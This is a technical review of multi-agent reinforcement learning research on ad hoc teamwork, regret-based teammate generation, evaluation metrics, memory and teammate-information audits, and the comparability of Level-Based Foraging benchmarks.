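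### Generating teammates that expose weaknesses

L-BRDiv settles on its training teammates before the learner starts to practise. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate new teammates in response to what the learner still does badly. They measure its weakness by cooperative regret:

regret = return of the best response with this teammate − return of the learner with the same teammate

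If the best response to Dee earns 0.5 with her and the learner earns 0.1, the learner's regret is 0.4. For a fixed set of test teammates, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return, because the learner cannot change the best response's return. When the test teammates are unknown, ROTATE is designed to reduce the largest regret that any competent teammate could cause.

In some tasks, no learner can reduce its worst-case regret to zero. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones, much like the assignment problem in Cooperative Navigation. The learner may be paired with Bob, who always takes the first object, or Cal, who always takes the second. If success earns a reward of 1 and the learner takes the first object with probability *q*, its regret is *q* with Bob and 1 − *q* with Cal, so the larger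 of the two is always at least 1/2. In a longer task, the learner could watch its teammate before choosing.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the learner's policy.
2. Train a new teammate from scratch, together with a best response to it. The teammate tries to increase the learner's regret while remaining competent.
3. Add the teammate to a store that holds all the earlier ones.
4. Train the learner with teammates drawn evenly from the store.

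On foraging, ROTATE repeated this process 30 times, with 10 million steps of experience for each new teammate and 2 million for the learner. The store keeps the learner from forgetting how to work with earlier teammates, and test returns were lower without it.

### Why the teammates must stay competent

Regret alone is a poor measure of a teammate's usefulness. Suppose a teammate can choose X, which earns the team 5 whatever the learner does, or Y, which earns 1 if the learner responds correctly and 0 otherwise. If the learner responds correctly 60% of the time, its regret is 0 with X and 0.4 with Y. A teammate that only maximises regret chooses Y, although the team can then earn at most 1. ROTATE therefore adds the best response's return, multiplied by a weight λ, to the teammate's objective. X then scores 5λ and Y scores 0.4 + λ, so X is the better choice when λ is above 0.1.

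A teammate can also be competent at the start of an episode and useless later. For example, a forager might help only while its partner stays on the path its best response would take, and stand still for good once the partner leaves it. The best response collects everything and the learner collects almost nothing, so regret is very high. But once the learner has left the path, no action earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. ROTATE discourages such sabotage by also starting games from positions the learner has reached and letting the best response take over, so the teammate must still be able to succeed from there.

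With the weights used for foraging, a teammate that fully maximised this objective would earn at least 80% of the highest possible average return when paired with its best response. Training can fall short of this maximum. Wang and colleagues inspected one group of 30 foraging teammates and found that two had ended up standing idle.

The ROTATE paper also introduces a five-round game in which either agent can end play with a penalty. Teammates trained to maximise regret from the start of the game were almost certain to end play in over a third of the 341 possible positions, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did. The benefit was less clear on the main benchmarks, where requiring competence only from the start of the episode already closed part of the gap to ROTATE on four of six tasks.

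### ROTATE's scores and its thirteen test teammates

The foraging task used a 7×7 grid with two agents and three foods, all of which needed both agents. Everyone saw the whole grid. An episode ended after 100 steps, or earlier if the agents collided or took an invalid action. The test teammates came from three sources:

- Six scripted agents collected the food in a fixed order: row by row, column by column, either of these in reverse, nearest first or furthest first.
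- Two came from the independent learning method IPPO. One of them was a copy saved partway through training.
- Five came from BRDiv and were therefore trained to suit one partner and not others.

The comparison included six other ways of training a learner. The third column gives the average share of food collected, and the last gives the lowest score with any one teammate, relative to the best response:

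| Method | Source of training teammates | Food collected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | New teammates that raise the learner's regret but stay competent | 89.5% | 0.79 |
| CoMeDi | One at a time, each a poor match for earlier ones | 85.8% | 0.78 |
| COLE | One at a time, each trained mostly with hard partners | 82.5% | 0.72 |
| FCP | Many separately trained teams, saved at several stages | 77.9% | 0.62 |
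| BRDiv | Three pairs trained to be incompatible | 77.2% | 0.64 |
| PAIRED | A regret-raising teammate that keeps changing, with no store | 63.8% | 0.53 |
| Minimax Return | New teammates that lower the learner's return | 19.0% | 0.15 |

ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi in food collected is small but clear, as their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (88.9 to 90.1 for ROTATE, 85.1 to 86.6 for CoMeDi). In the worst case, the two methods are indistinguishable. FCP was at a disadvantage because it used about 106 million steps in total, while the others used 360 million.

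A partner trained for one of ROTATE's teammates collected about 85% of the food when paired with a different one. Wang and colleagues conclude that foraging has few truly incompatible conventions. This is probably because agents that see the whole grid can follow each other to the food, which the agents in the L-BRDiv experiments could not do. An agent can therefore score well on this task without learning much about its teammate.

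Minimax Return scored very low because it doesn't require training teammates to be competent. Practice with obstructive partners taught the learner to be self-sufficient, which doesn't help when every food needs two agents. The same method came first in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, because each cook there can prepare and deliver soup alone.

Two extensions came closer to the conditions of the belief study. In the first, agents could see only two cells in each direction, and ROTATE scored 0.75 and CoMeDi 0.70, both with recurrent policies. Adding a network that estimates the hidden state raised ROTATE's score to 0.89. This network identified the teammate's position only about 36% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing, so even a rough belief seems to have helped. In the second, two learners joined two teammates, and ROTATE scored 0.89 and CoMeDi 0.67.

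### Recognising teams from a known list

A learner may fail with a stranger because it has never practised a suitable response, or because it cannot work out which response the stranger calls for. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, isolate the second problem by testing only with teams and tasks that the learner has met before. Their method works as follows:

1. For each combination of team and task, train a policy that works well with that team, and save what the learner observed and did.
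2. Train a recurrent classifier to recognise the combination from these records.
3. During a test, update the probability of each combination after every observation, and mix the trained policies in those proportions.

If the classifier gives one team a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and their policies would load with probabilities of 1 and 0.5 respectively, the learner loads with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Unlike the belief methods, RecBayes never uses the full state or the teammates' actions, even in training.

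The experiments used foraging and a predator-prey game on grids of 7×7 and 10×10, with a 5×5 view. The larger worlds had 970,200 states, compared with at most 4,831 in earlier work on ATPO, which needs an explicit model of every task. The paper also gives a figure of 2^125 possible observations, but this assumes that each of the 125 entries in the learner's view can vary independently. Most of those combinations could never occur, such as those that place one teammate in several cells at once.

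Teams followed one of three strategies. In the simplest, agents went to the closest target and ignored obstacles, while in the other two they planned around their teammates. Some tasks specified which side each agent had to approach the target from, and others left the choice open. In each test, the learner replaced a random member of a team, and the researchers counted the steps until the team finished.

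The paper graphs the classifier's beliefs instead of giving an accuracy rate, and states that the classifier eventually identified every team and task correctly. It recognised tasks faster than teams. Yet the learner's weakest results came when it had to identify the task, so a short period of doubt about the task seems to reduce performance more than a longer period of doubt about the team. The reason may be that an agent on the wrong side of a food item blocks the teammate assigned to that side.

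RecBayes cannot identify a team outside its list. Its classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the known combinations, so it would treat an unfamiliar team as a mixture of known ones.

### Which score to report

Ribeiro and colleagues scale their results so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the team member that the learner replaced. On the larger foraging grid, with both team and task unknown, one version of RecBayes scored 0.92, which they class as near optimal. However, the team with the learner took 37.4 steps on average, compared with 10.3 for the original team. The score is still high because a random policy took 339 steps, so 27 extra steps lower it only slightly. Much of that difference did not come from having to identify the team and task, since a similar agent that was told both still took 26.7 steps.

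Scores on this scale can also exceed 1. In one predator-prey test, the original member was a poor hunter and RecBayes scored 1.10. A score relative to the best response avoids both problems if the best response is estimated well. Wang and colleagues estimated it in much the same way as *JaxAHT* did. One of the BRDiv foragers allowed at most 62.5% of the food to be collected, so a learner that collected 60% with it did very well, but the same result would be poor with the scripted foragers, whose limit was 100%.

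The choice between the average and the worst case can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two learners, Ann and Eve, each play with three teammates:

| Teammate | Best response | Ann's return | Eve's return | Ann's relative score | Eve's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cal | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Dee | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
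| Average | | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Worst case | | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Ann has the higher average return, but Eve has the better worst case. Eve also has the higher average relative score, because dividing by the best response's return gives more weight to her good work with Dee. Eve's raw return is lowest with Dee, but she comes closest to the best response with her. She has the most room to improve with Cal.

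Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, provide a real example. Their method changes how often the learner meets each training partner, shifting practice towards the partners with whom it has the lowest return or the highest regret. They tested it on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and on a cooking game, but not on foraging. With the nine training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each measure had a different winner:

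| Learner | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with all partners equally | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Trained to raise its lowest return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Trained to reduce its highest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

One partner always defects, and nobody can earn more than 3 points with it. The learner trained to raise its lowest return earned those 3 points by mostly defecting, but fell up to 9 points short of the best possible return with another partner. Judging learners by their lowest return can therefore favour one that rarely cooperates. Regret avoids this problem because it measures the shortfall from the best possible return, which is small with a partner with whom nobody can do well.

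The average is the natural choice if the test set resembles the teammates a learner will meet, but it changes with the number of teammates of each kind. Adding two more teammates like Bob to the example would put Ann ahead of Eve on relative score as well. The worst case does not depend on these numbers, but a single odd teammate can determine it. It is also harder to measure precisely. ROTATE's confidence interval on foraging was about 1 percentage point wide for the average share of food and 16 points wide for the worst-case score.

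### Do scripted teammates stand in for people?

None of these four studies tested foraging with human teammates. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had six people play their foraging games in the learner's place, so the results show how well people cope with scripted teammates.

The closest evidence comes from Overcooked, where Wang and colleagues trained networks to imitate recorded human players and paired each learner with these imitators. In the Cramped Room kitchen, ROTATE and CoMeDi took the top two places with both the usual test teammates and the imitators. FCP came third of seven with the usual teammates but last with the imitators, where it scored 0.24 compared with ROTATE's 0.84. Even the imitators are only a substitute for people, who can also learn about their partner as they play.

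Substituting agents trained by reinforcement learning can also bias the test. In the Overcooked tests, FCP did especially well with IPPO teammates, probably because it trains its own teammates in the same way. If the test set had included more IPPO agents, the same FCP agent would have scored higher.

Testing with partners from another research group is a stricter check. In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues tested their learners first with partners they had trained themselves with a different random seed, and then with partners from the public Melting Pot benchmark. The learner trained to raise its lowest return had the best average both times, so in this case the method that did best with the researchers' own partners also did best with the public ones. That learner scored 196 with the researchers' partners and 274 with the public ones, compared with 151 and 172 for the learner that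 met all training partners equally often.

Scripted foragers also never adapt to the learner. In the *NestRL* foraging experiment, established methods did far worse with new partners that adapted than with fixed ones, a weakness that adding more fixed scripts to a test set would not reveal.

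## Whether high scores require memory and attention to teammates

An agent's return measures how well it did with its teammates, but not whether it took notice of them. It may have reacted to whatever was in view, or followed a fixed routine that happened to suit the team. Researchers can test whether an agent's actions depend on its memory and its teammates, and whether its return would fall without that information.

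### Hidden information and information that matters

A task can hide much of its state without becoming harder, but memory helps when the hidden part affects reward. Suppose Ann is at a fork, sees only empty cells and can go left or right. A few steps ago she passed the only food, which is now out of view and equally likely to be on either side. She earns 1 if she remembers the side and 0.5 on average if she doesn't.

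Now suppose there is food on both sides. Ann sees just as little, but she earns 1 whichever way she goes, so memory can't raise her score. She might still use it, for instance by always returning to the side where she passed the food, but a reactive policy that always goes left would earn the same.

An agent's actions can therefore depend on its past even when remembering doesn't increase its reward. In a 2026 audit of 37 cooperative scenarios, Tessera and colleagues checked both whether agents' actions depended on their past and whether remembering it increased their reward.

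### What the audit measured

The researchers trained teams with reactive and recurrent versions of IPPO and MAPPO, using ten random seeds for each. They did not use MAPPO on the original Overcooked layouts, where agents see everything and a central critic adds no information. Agents in a team did not share networks.

The first measure is the memory gap, the difference in average return *J* between recurrent (RNN) and reactive (FF, for "feed-forward") policies:

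Δ_Mem = J(π_RNN) − J(π_FF)

Tessera and colleagues paired runs with the same scenario, algorithm and seed, and compared them using a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. At their 5% threshold, about two of the 37 scenarios would pass by chance if memory helped in none of them.

The other measures rely on conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another beyond what a third already reveals. At the fork, an observer who knows only Ann's current view has one bit of uncertainty about whether she will go left or right. If she always returns to the side where she passed the food, her history removes all of that uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. If she returns to it only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

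−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and her history supplies the other 0.53. If the food were in view and she walked towards it 90% of the time whatever she remembered, her history would add nothing to what the view already reveals.

This measures how much an agent's action depends on its own history. A similar measure, private information flow (PIF), involves two agents. Let τ_i be Ann's record of past observations and actions and O_i her current observation, and let τ_j and O_j be the same for Bob. If A_j is Bob's next action, then

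PIF(i→j) = I(τ_i, O_i; A_j | τ_j, O_j) = H(A_j | τ_j, O_j) − H(A_j | τ_j, O_j, τ_i, O_i)

*I* is conditional mutual information and *H* is uncertainty. The first *H* is an observer's uncertainty with only Bob's record, and the second is the uncertainty with Ann's record as well. If these are 0.8 and 0.6 bits, PIF is the difference, 0.2 bits. Dividing by 0.8 gives a normalised value of 0.25, so Ann's record removes a quarter of the uncertainty left after seeing Bob's.

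Two further measures concern coordination. One tests whether agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain. The other tests whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action after accounting for the second agent's own past.

Estimates from a limited sample are rarely exactly zero, even when the variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. If Bob moved left, left and right and then loaded, a shuffled version might be right, left, load, left. He takes each action as often as before, but the order no longer fits what he or Ann saw. They counted a property as present if the original value was higher than the average for the shuffled data for at least one agent under at least one training method.

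### Results across 37 scenarios

| Environment | Memory raises return | Teammate information helps predict actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks, including Simple Spread | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-style battles), original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
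| MaBrax (agents control parts of one robot) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Recurrent policies did significantly better in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). The measure of history dependence was above its shuffled baseline in all 37, so in the other 21 the agents' actions seemed to depend on the past without reliably improving performance.

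The 43% depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers included. Memory helped in all 15 particle and StarCraft-style scenarios but in none of the 16 Overcooked layouts, so including fewer Overcooked layouts would have raised the percentage.

Memory could be useful in a scenario even if recurrent policies score no higher than reactive ones, because the difficulty of training recurrent networks could hide the benefit. In MaBrax's Ant task, the median difference was 1,028 points in favour of the reactive policies. A recurrent network can in principle ignore its memory and behave like a reactive one, so that deficit must come from the difficulty of training.

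### Why teammate information is hard to measure

The result for teammate information needs more caution because PIF, by its definition, should be exactly zero in every scenario, however well Ann and Bob cooperate. Bob chooses his actions using only his own observations, memory and random draws. An observer who made full use of Bob's record would therefore learn nothing more about his next action from Ann's.

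Positive estimates must therefore come from sampling error or from the estimator failing to use all the information in Bob's record. In the particle tasks, a recurrent agent's memory is a list of 128 numbers. The estimator compares each situation with the most similar ones in the sample, and it may miss much of the information in those numbers. Ann's record can then improve the prediction by containing the same information in another form. The shuffled baseline does not correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between Bob's actions and his own record.

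The measure of history dependence has the same weakness. A reactive policy uses only the current observation, so its true history dependence is zero. Yet in the original Overcooked layouts, the audit's estimates for reactive policies range from 0.10 to 0.17, and in four of the five layouts they are higher than the estimates for recurrent policies.

The PIF estimates passed the test in only one of the five original Overcooked layouts, where agents see everything, but in nine of the eleven V2 layouts, whose designers deliberately hid information. Tessera and colleagues regard this difference as validation of the measure. It suggests that the estimates respond to hidden information, but a positive result does not show that Bob was paying attention to Ann.

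Small differences can also decide whether a scenario passes. All five original Overcooked layouts passed the test for simultaneous coordination, with values of only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PyPI page for the audit's software, *dec pomdp diagnostics*, gives an example with randomly generated observations and actions, in which PIF is 0.0377, compared with 0.0355 after shuffling. Under the audit's rule, teammate information would count as helpful in this random data. The software avoids this error by requiring a margin of 0.01.

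The measure of coordination over time is closer to a test of attention. It leaves out Bob's current observation, so it can detect when Bob sees the result of Ann's action and responds. But it can also be positive if Ann saw a food item before Bob did and both walked towards it. According to PyPI, none of the measures establishes causal influence.

### What memory could add in Simple Spread

Simple Spread met every criterion, and memory raised return by a median of 2.50. This is surprising because Papoudakis and colleagues listed the task as fully observable, although agents cannot see their teammates' velocities, including in the version audited. That version comes from the library described in *JaxMARL* (2023), whose developers ran 1,000 episodes of random play to check that its observations and rewards match those of the PettingZoo version.

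Memory can help make up for the missing velocities. Suppose Ann is standing still and Bob is 0.5 to her right. With a reactive policy, Ann cannot tell whether he is approaching or moving away. If she remembers that he was 0.6 away one step earlier, she can infer that he is approaching and then avoid a collision or leave him the landmark he is heading for. Memory could also help her stick to a choice between two equally good landmarks.

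In Cooperative Navigation, the team does not need memory to divide the landmarks. Every agent sees the positions of all agents and landmarks, so three reactive agents could each work out the same fastest pairing of agents with landmarks and follow it.

The gain is also modest. If the 2.50 gain is in one agent's return under PettingZoo's default settings, with 25 steps and equal weights for landmark distances and collisions, it would equal a reduction of 0.2 per step in the sum of the three landmark distances, or five fewer collisions per episode. For scale, coordinates in the arena start between −1 and 1. The audit does not report distances and collisions separately, so the whole gain could come from fewer collisions.

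Some of the gain may also come from unequal training. Reactive MAPPO played 128 games in parallel, while recurrent MAPPO played 16. Both trained for 10 million steps and updated their networks after every 128 steps of each game, so the reactive version had about 610 rounds of updates and the recurrent version about 4,900. They also used different activation functions. The two versions of IPPO did not differ in these ways, but the audit's table gives only one gain per scenario, so it does not show how much memory helped under IPPO alone.

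Tessera and colleagues interpret the high PIF in Simple Spread as a sign that agents use each other's private trajectories to avoid choosing the same landmark. But Ann's and Bob's observations contain nearly the same facts, so an imperfect estimator could mistake shared information for private information.

A test with noisy observations gives more direct evidence that agents used what they saw. The researchers added random noise, up to half of each feature's standard deviation, to the observations of reactive IPPO agents. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, a particle task in which two agents can send each other messages about their goals. But the noise affected every part of the observation, so returns could also have fallen for agents that watched only the landmarks. Adding noise only to teammates' positions would be a better test of attention to teammates.

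The Farama Foundation's documentation describes Cooperative Navigation as generally solvable even with the newer settings that hide distant agents and landmarks, because agents can learn to cover nearby landmarks without global information. If so, hiding teammates entirely may lower scores only slightly, although knowing the velocities of visible teammates may raise them a little.

### How agents succeed without looking

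*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows how a team can do well while ignoring its observations. The researchers designed a Prediction Game in which four agents each choose an action at every step and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the agents share a reward for accurate predictions.

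The game seems to require careful attention to others, but agents that learn together can make themselves easy to predict. If Ann always chooses action 1 and Bob always chooses action 3, each can learn the other's habit from the reward alone. To test this, the researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations at all, not even of their own past actions. They then replaced two members of each trained team with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions:

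| Agents, trained with IPPO | Score with the original team | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, reactive network | 9.23 | 4.62 |

In their original teams, the blind agents did almost as well as the others. With the fixed partners, the confidence intervals of all four overlap, so the agents that could see had no clear advantage. Those agents had never needed to learn from their partners' actions. Part of the drop with the fixed partners was unavoidable, because no agent can know the first action of a cycle with a random start.

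The researchers next trained new agents with two fixed partners from the beginning. A partner might repeat each action three times, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. A reactive agent that has just seen action 1 cannot tell whether the partner is about to switch, so if it always predicts a repeat, it is right two thirds of the time. A recurrent agent can count the repeats and also predict the switch. The recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, the reactive agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. The same kind of recurrent network that had earlier learned to ignore its partners now used both observation and memory.

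The altered game resembles ad hoc teamwork because the fixed partners do not adapt to the learner. Memory became useful because the partners' cycles started at random and the last action alone did not reveal the next one. Fixed partners do not always make memory necessary, since even a blind agent could learn to predict a partner that always chose action 2.

Tessera and colleagues also examined three existing benchmarks. In MaBrax, reactive policies outperformed recurrent ones, and blind agents still earned substantial returns in some tasks. The researchers suggest that a robot's current joint angles and velocities are enough to determine the best movement.

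In Hanabi and the newer SMAX maps, measuring how much actions depended on memory revealed little about how much memory helped. The recurrent network's memory carried 32% of the largest possible amount of information about actions in Hanabi and 33% in SMAX. Yet recurrent policies did far better than reactive ones in SMAX and about the same in Hanabi. Memory may have helped less in Hanabi because players could see all the discarded cards and did not have to remember them. There was also little room for improvement, since IPPO and MAPPO averaged about 24 out of 25 points in *JaxMARL*'s tests.

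### Could a stronger algorithm use the information?

Both studies examined what particular algorithms learned. The 2025 experiments used only IPPO, and the audit used both IPPO and MAPPO. A stronger algorithm might use information that IPPO and MAPPO ignored. Tessera and colleagues accept this, and describe their results as dependencies "induced by the policy rather than strict environment requirements". But they also write that every particle scenario "demands" both forms of coordination, which their method cannot show.

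A task requires memory only if no reactive policy, including those nobody has trained, can earn the best possible return. This is harder to show than the opposite, which takes only one reactive policy that earns that return. The 2.50 gain in Simple Spread does not prove that the task requires memory, because a better reactive method might close the gap.

On the hardest foraging tasks, a weak algorithm may score no better with useful information than without it. MAPPO, for example, scored zero on the 11×11 task that Kontogiannis and colleagues later solved. If its reactive and recurrent versions both scored zero, comparing them would not show whether memory could help.

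The choice of algorithm also affects which conventions agents learn. The 2025 paper attributes arbitrary conventions mainly to benchmark design, but Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *High Entropy Leads to Symmetry Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that training can prevent them. They prove that, for any given Dec-POMDP, training with enough entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for keeping their actions varied, always leads to the same joint policy. Agents from separate training runs therefore work together as well as the original teams do.

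The proof covers only an idealised form of learning that keeps a separate table entry for each situation. Compatible agents can also still score poorly. In the game with ten levers, a very large reward for variety would make both players choose almost at random. They would average about 0.1 with any partner, whereas agreeing on the tenth lever would earn them 0.9.

### What follows for foraging and Wolfpack

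Neither the audit nor the 2025 study included Level-Based Foraging or Wolfpack, so the figure of 16 in 37 is not the probability that either task requires memory. Some conclusions still follow from the tasks' rules and other experiments.

When agents in Level-Based Foraging can see the whole grid, they observe its full current state, because they have no momentum and so no velocities to infer. If the team trains together and its agents also know how many steps remain, some joint policy that uses only the current observation must do as well as any policy with memory. A high score in this setting is therefore not evidence that the agents use memory.

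A learner with a full view still cannot see the types of unfamiliar teammates, though their earlier moves may reveal them. Knowing these types helps only if the learner should respond differently to each. That is probably the case in Wolfpack, where no single learner did best with every type of teammate. However, the GPL experiments could not show how much having memory helped, because all the single learners had it.

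The closest evidence for foraging is Albrecht and Stone's experiment, in which the learner completed far more games with its teammate's correct parameters than with random ones. The difference overstates how much knowing the parameters helps, since acting on false beliefs can be worse than having none. A fairer comparison would be with a learner trained to do as well as possible without knowing the parameters.

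Memory can be more useful when sight is restricted, because a forager can remember food and teammates that it no longer sees. The reactive PPO learner's poor foraging returns in the belief study are only weak evidence of this, because the learner differed from the other methods in more than memory. The Simple Spread result does not show whether Penalised Cooperative Navigation requires memory, because the learner in that task usually cannot see the other destination.

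Researchers could measure the value of memory in all three tasks by training the same learner with and without it, under full and restricted sight. With full sight, they could add a third learner that is told its teammates' types. If the teammates' policies are reactive, the best return with known types is an upper limit on what any learner could achieve by remembering their behaviour. If a reactive learner reaches that limit without knowing the types, inferring them would not improve its return.

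## How far a score carries beyond the task

A team's score describes one configuration of a task, even when it reflects cooperation. Researchers can change the grid, how far agents can see and the reward, and still call the task Level-Based Foraging, so scores in two papers may come from quite different problems.

### Four papers, eight foraging tasks

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the task varies. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, introduced QCoFr, a value decomposition method that models how groups of agents affect the team's return. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, trained teams to use past episodes to adapt to a new food position. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, condensed each agent's history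 into a few learned "concepts". In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a language model designs the messages that agents exchange. Each paper has two foraging tasks:

| Paper | Grid, agents and foods | View | Reward | Start positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 10×10 with 3 agents and 3 foods, or 4 agents and 2 foods | "2×2" | Share of food collected, minus 0.002 for moving | Random |
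| Jiang and colleagues | 7×7 or 9×9 with 3 agents and 1 food | Adjacent cells | 0.33 when each agent first reaches the food, plus 1 for loading it | Agents fixed, food varies between tasks |
| *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 8×8 with 2 agents and 2 foods, or 11×11 with 6 agents and 4 foods | 3×3 | Share of food collected, with results given as success rates | Not specified |
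| Sun and colleagues | 10×10 with 4 agents and 2 foods, or 6 agents and 4 foods | 5×5 | Reward for food, minus 0.002 at every step | Not specified |

Jiang and colleagues' returns cannot be compared with the others because their version adds a reward of 0.33 for each of the three agents that reaches the food, which raises the maximum return from 1 to 1.99. A return of 0.99 is almost perfect in the ordinary version, but in theirs it could mean that all three agents reached the food in every episode and never loaded it.

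Success rates and returns also differ. On the 11×11 grid, all four foods have the same level, so each is worth a quarter of the total return. If success means collecting all four, a team that always collects three has a return of 0.75 and a success rate of zero.

Small penalties can also change a score. Xu and colleagues don't penalize an agent for waiting beside a food, but Sun and colleagues penalize waiting as much as moving. If the food rewards add up to 1 and a team takes all 50 steps to finish, Sun and colleagues' rule lowers its return to 0.9. If the penalty applies to each of four agents separately and the researchers add up the agents' rewards, the return falls to 0.6.

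Task descriptions can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues describe each agent's view as a 2×2 square centred on the agent, but a square two cells wide has no central cell. They probably mean a sight range of two, which covers 25 cells instead of 4. In task names, Jiang and colleagues use "20s" for a limit of 20 steps, while Papoudakis and colleagues use "2s" for a sight range of two.

The two four-agent tasks match most closely. They have the same grid, number of foods and episode length, and the agents train for about a million steps in each. Both papers also tested QMIX, so its results can help check how similar the setups are. If QMIX learned much faster in one paper, the tasks or the software must differ. But both papers show their foraging results only in graphs, so the comparison can only be rough.

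Sun and colleagues credit their method's lead over QMIX to a better way of estimating each agent's value, but some of the lead could come from agents sharing information when they act. In the paper's description, each agent's choice depends on a summary of every agent's concepts, including those of teammates it cannot see. QMIX agents act only on their own observations and memory.

### When several methods reach the top

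A task can't distinguish between methods that all reach its maximum score, as six of nine did on one two-agent task in 2021. The tied methods may still differ in reliability, because a short test can miss occasional failures. Xu et al. and Sun et al. used 32 episodes for each test. Over 32 episodes, a team that succeeds 99% of the time has a 72% chance of a perfect result, and one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 19% chance.

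Close scores below the maximum cause a similar problem. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests CD3T, which divides a task into subtasks and assigns agents to them. On two foraging tasks, CD3T finished only slightly ahead of several other methods. Its advantage over QPLEX came in the middle of training, between 100,000 and 600,000 steps. Faster learning is useful when experience is hard to collect, but it does not necessarily lead to better cooperation by the end of training.

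A task can also be too easy to reveal what a new method adds. Where VDN simply adds up the agents' individual values, QCoFr feeds them into continued fractions of the form

1 / (w_1 Q + 1 / (w_2 Q + …))

*Q* is the list of individual values, and each *w* is a set of learned weights. The number of layers, called the depth, determines how many agents can take part in an interaction. With a depth of 3, for example, the method can represent an effect that requires three agents.

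On foraging, QCoFr was only competitive with existing methods. Xu and colleagues explain that "the simplified task design inherently constrains the model's capacity" to benefit from larger interactions. On StarCraft, however, a depth of 2 clearly beat a depth of 1 on two maps, and a depth of 6 worked best on a harder map with six agents.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is plausible for ordinary foraging. If three agents and a food have random levels from 1 to 3, the food requires all three agents only when its level is 3 and every agent's level is 1, which has probability 1/81. In the cooperative-only setting, every food requires all three. The limitation therefore comes from the chosen configuration as much as from foraging itself. They could have used the cooperative-only setting to compare depths of 1, 2 and 3.

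Researchers can also separate tied methods by enlarging the grid, but the new ranking may reflect how well each method explores. A paper that used only the 8×8 grid from the 2025 benchmark would give a very different impression of QMIX than a paper that used only the 9×9 grid. Results for a range of grid sizes would show where each method starts to fail.

### Seeds, tuning and the choice of tasks

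All five papers trained each method with five random seeds. Five is a small number when a method either solves a task or learns nothing, as QPLEX apparently did on one foraging task in 2025. If one method solves a task in 80% of training runs and another in 60%, the worse method comes out ahead 14% of the time and ties 21% of the time with five runs each. With 20 runs each, it comes out ahead about 6% of the time.

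Jiang and colleagues report confidence intervals over 50 test runs, but the runs come from only five trained models, each tested on ten tasks. Runs with the same model are not independent. If the intervals were calculated as if they were, they understate how much the results might change with newly trained models.

Tuning can favour a new method over its rivals. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports its own method's results at the best-performing value of one threshold, but uses published default settings for the rival methods. On StarCraft, the method's average win rate ranged from 77.2% to 82.9% across five values of this threshold. Some of that range may reflect real differences, but picking the best result also favours lucky ones. If all five settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of one point, the highest average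 would be about 1.2 points too high.

Changes to a rival method can matter even more. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of ACORM that saves computation by grouping agents' roles once instead of at every step. Its performance collapsed on nearly all the StarCraft maps, although the original had learned quickly at first. A reader who saw only this version's results would underestimate ACORM.

Researchers can also choose which tasks to report. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good, so that each has an even chance of leading on any task. The new method then has a 25% chance of leading on both of two tasks chosen in advance. If the researchers try six tasks and report two, they have an 89% chance of finding two on which it leads. Nothing in these papers suggests that the researchers did this, but a fixed set of tasks would prevent it.

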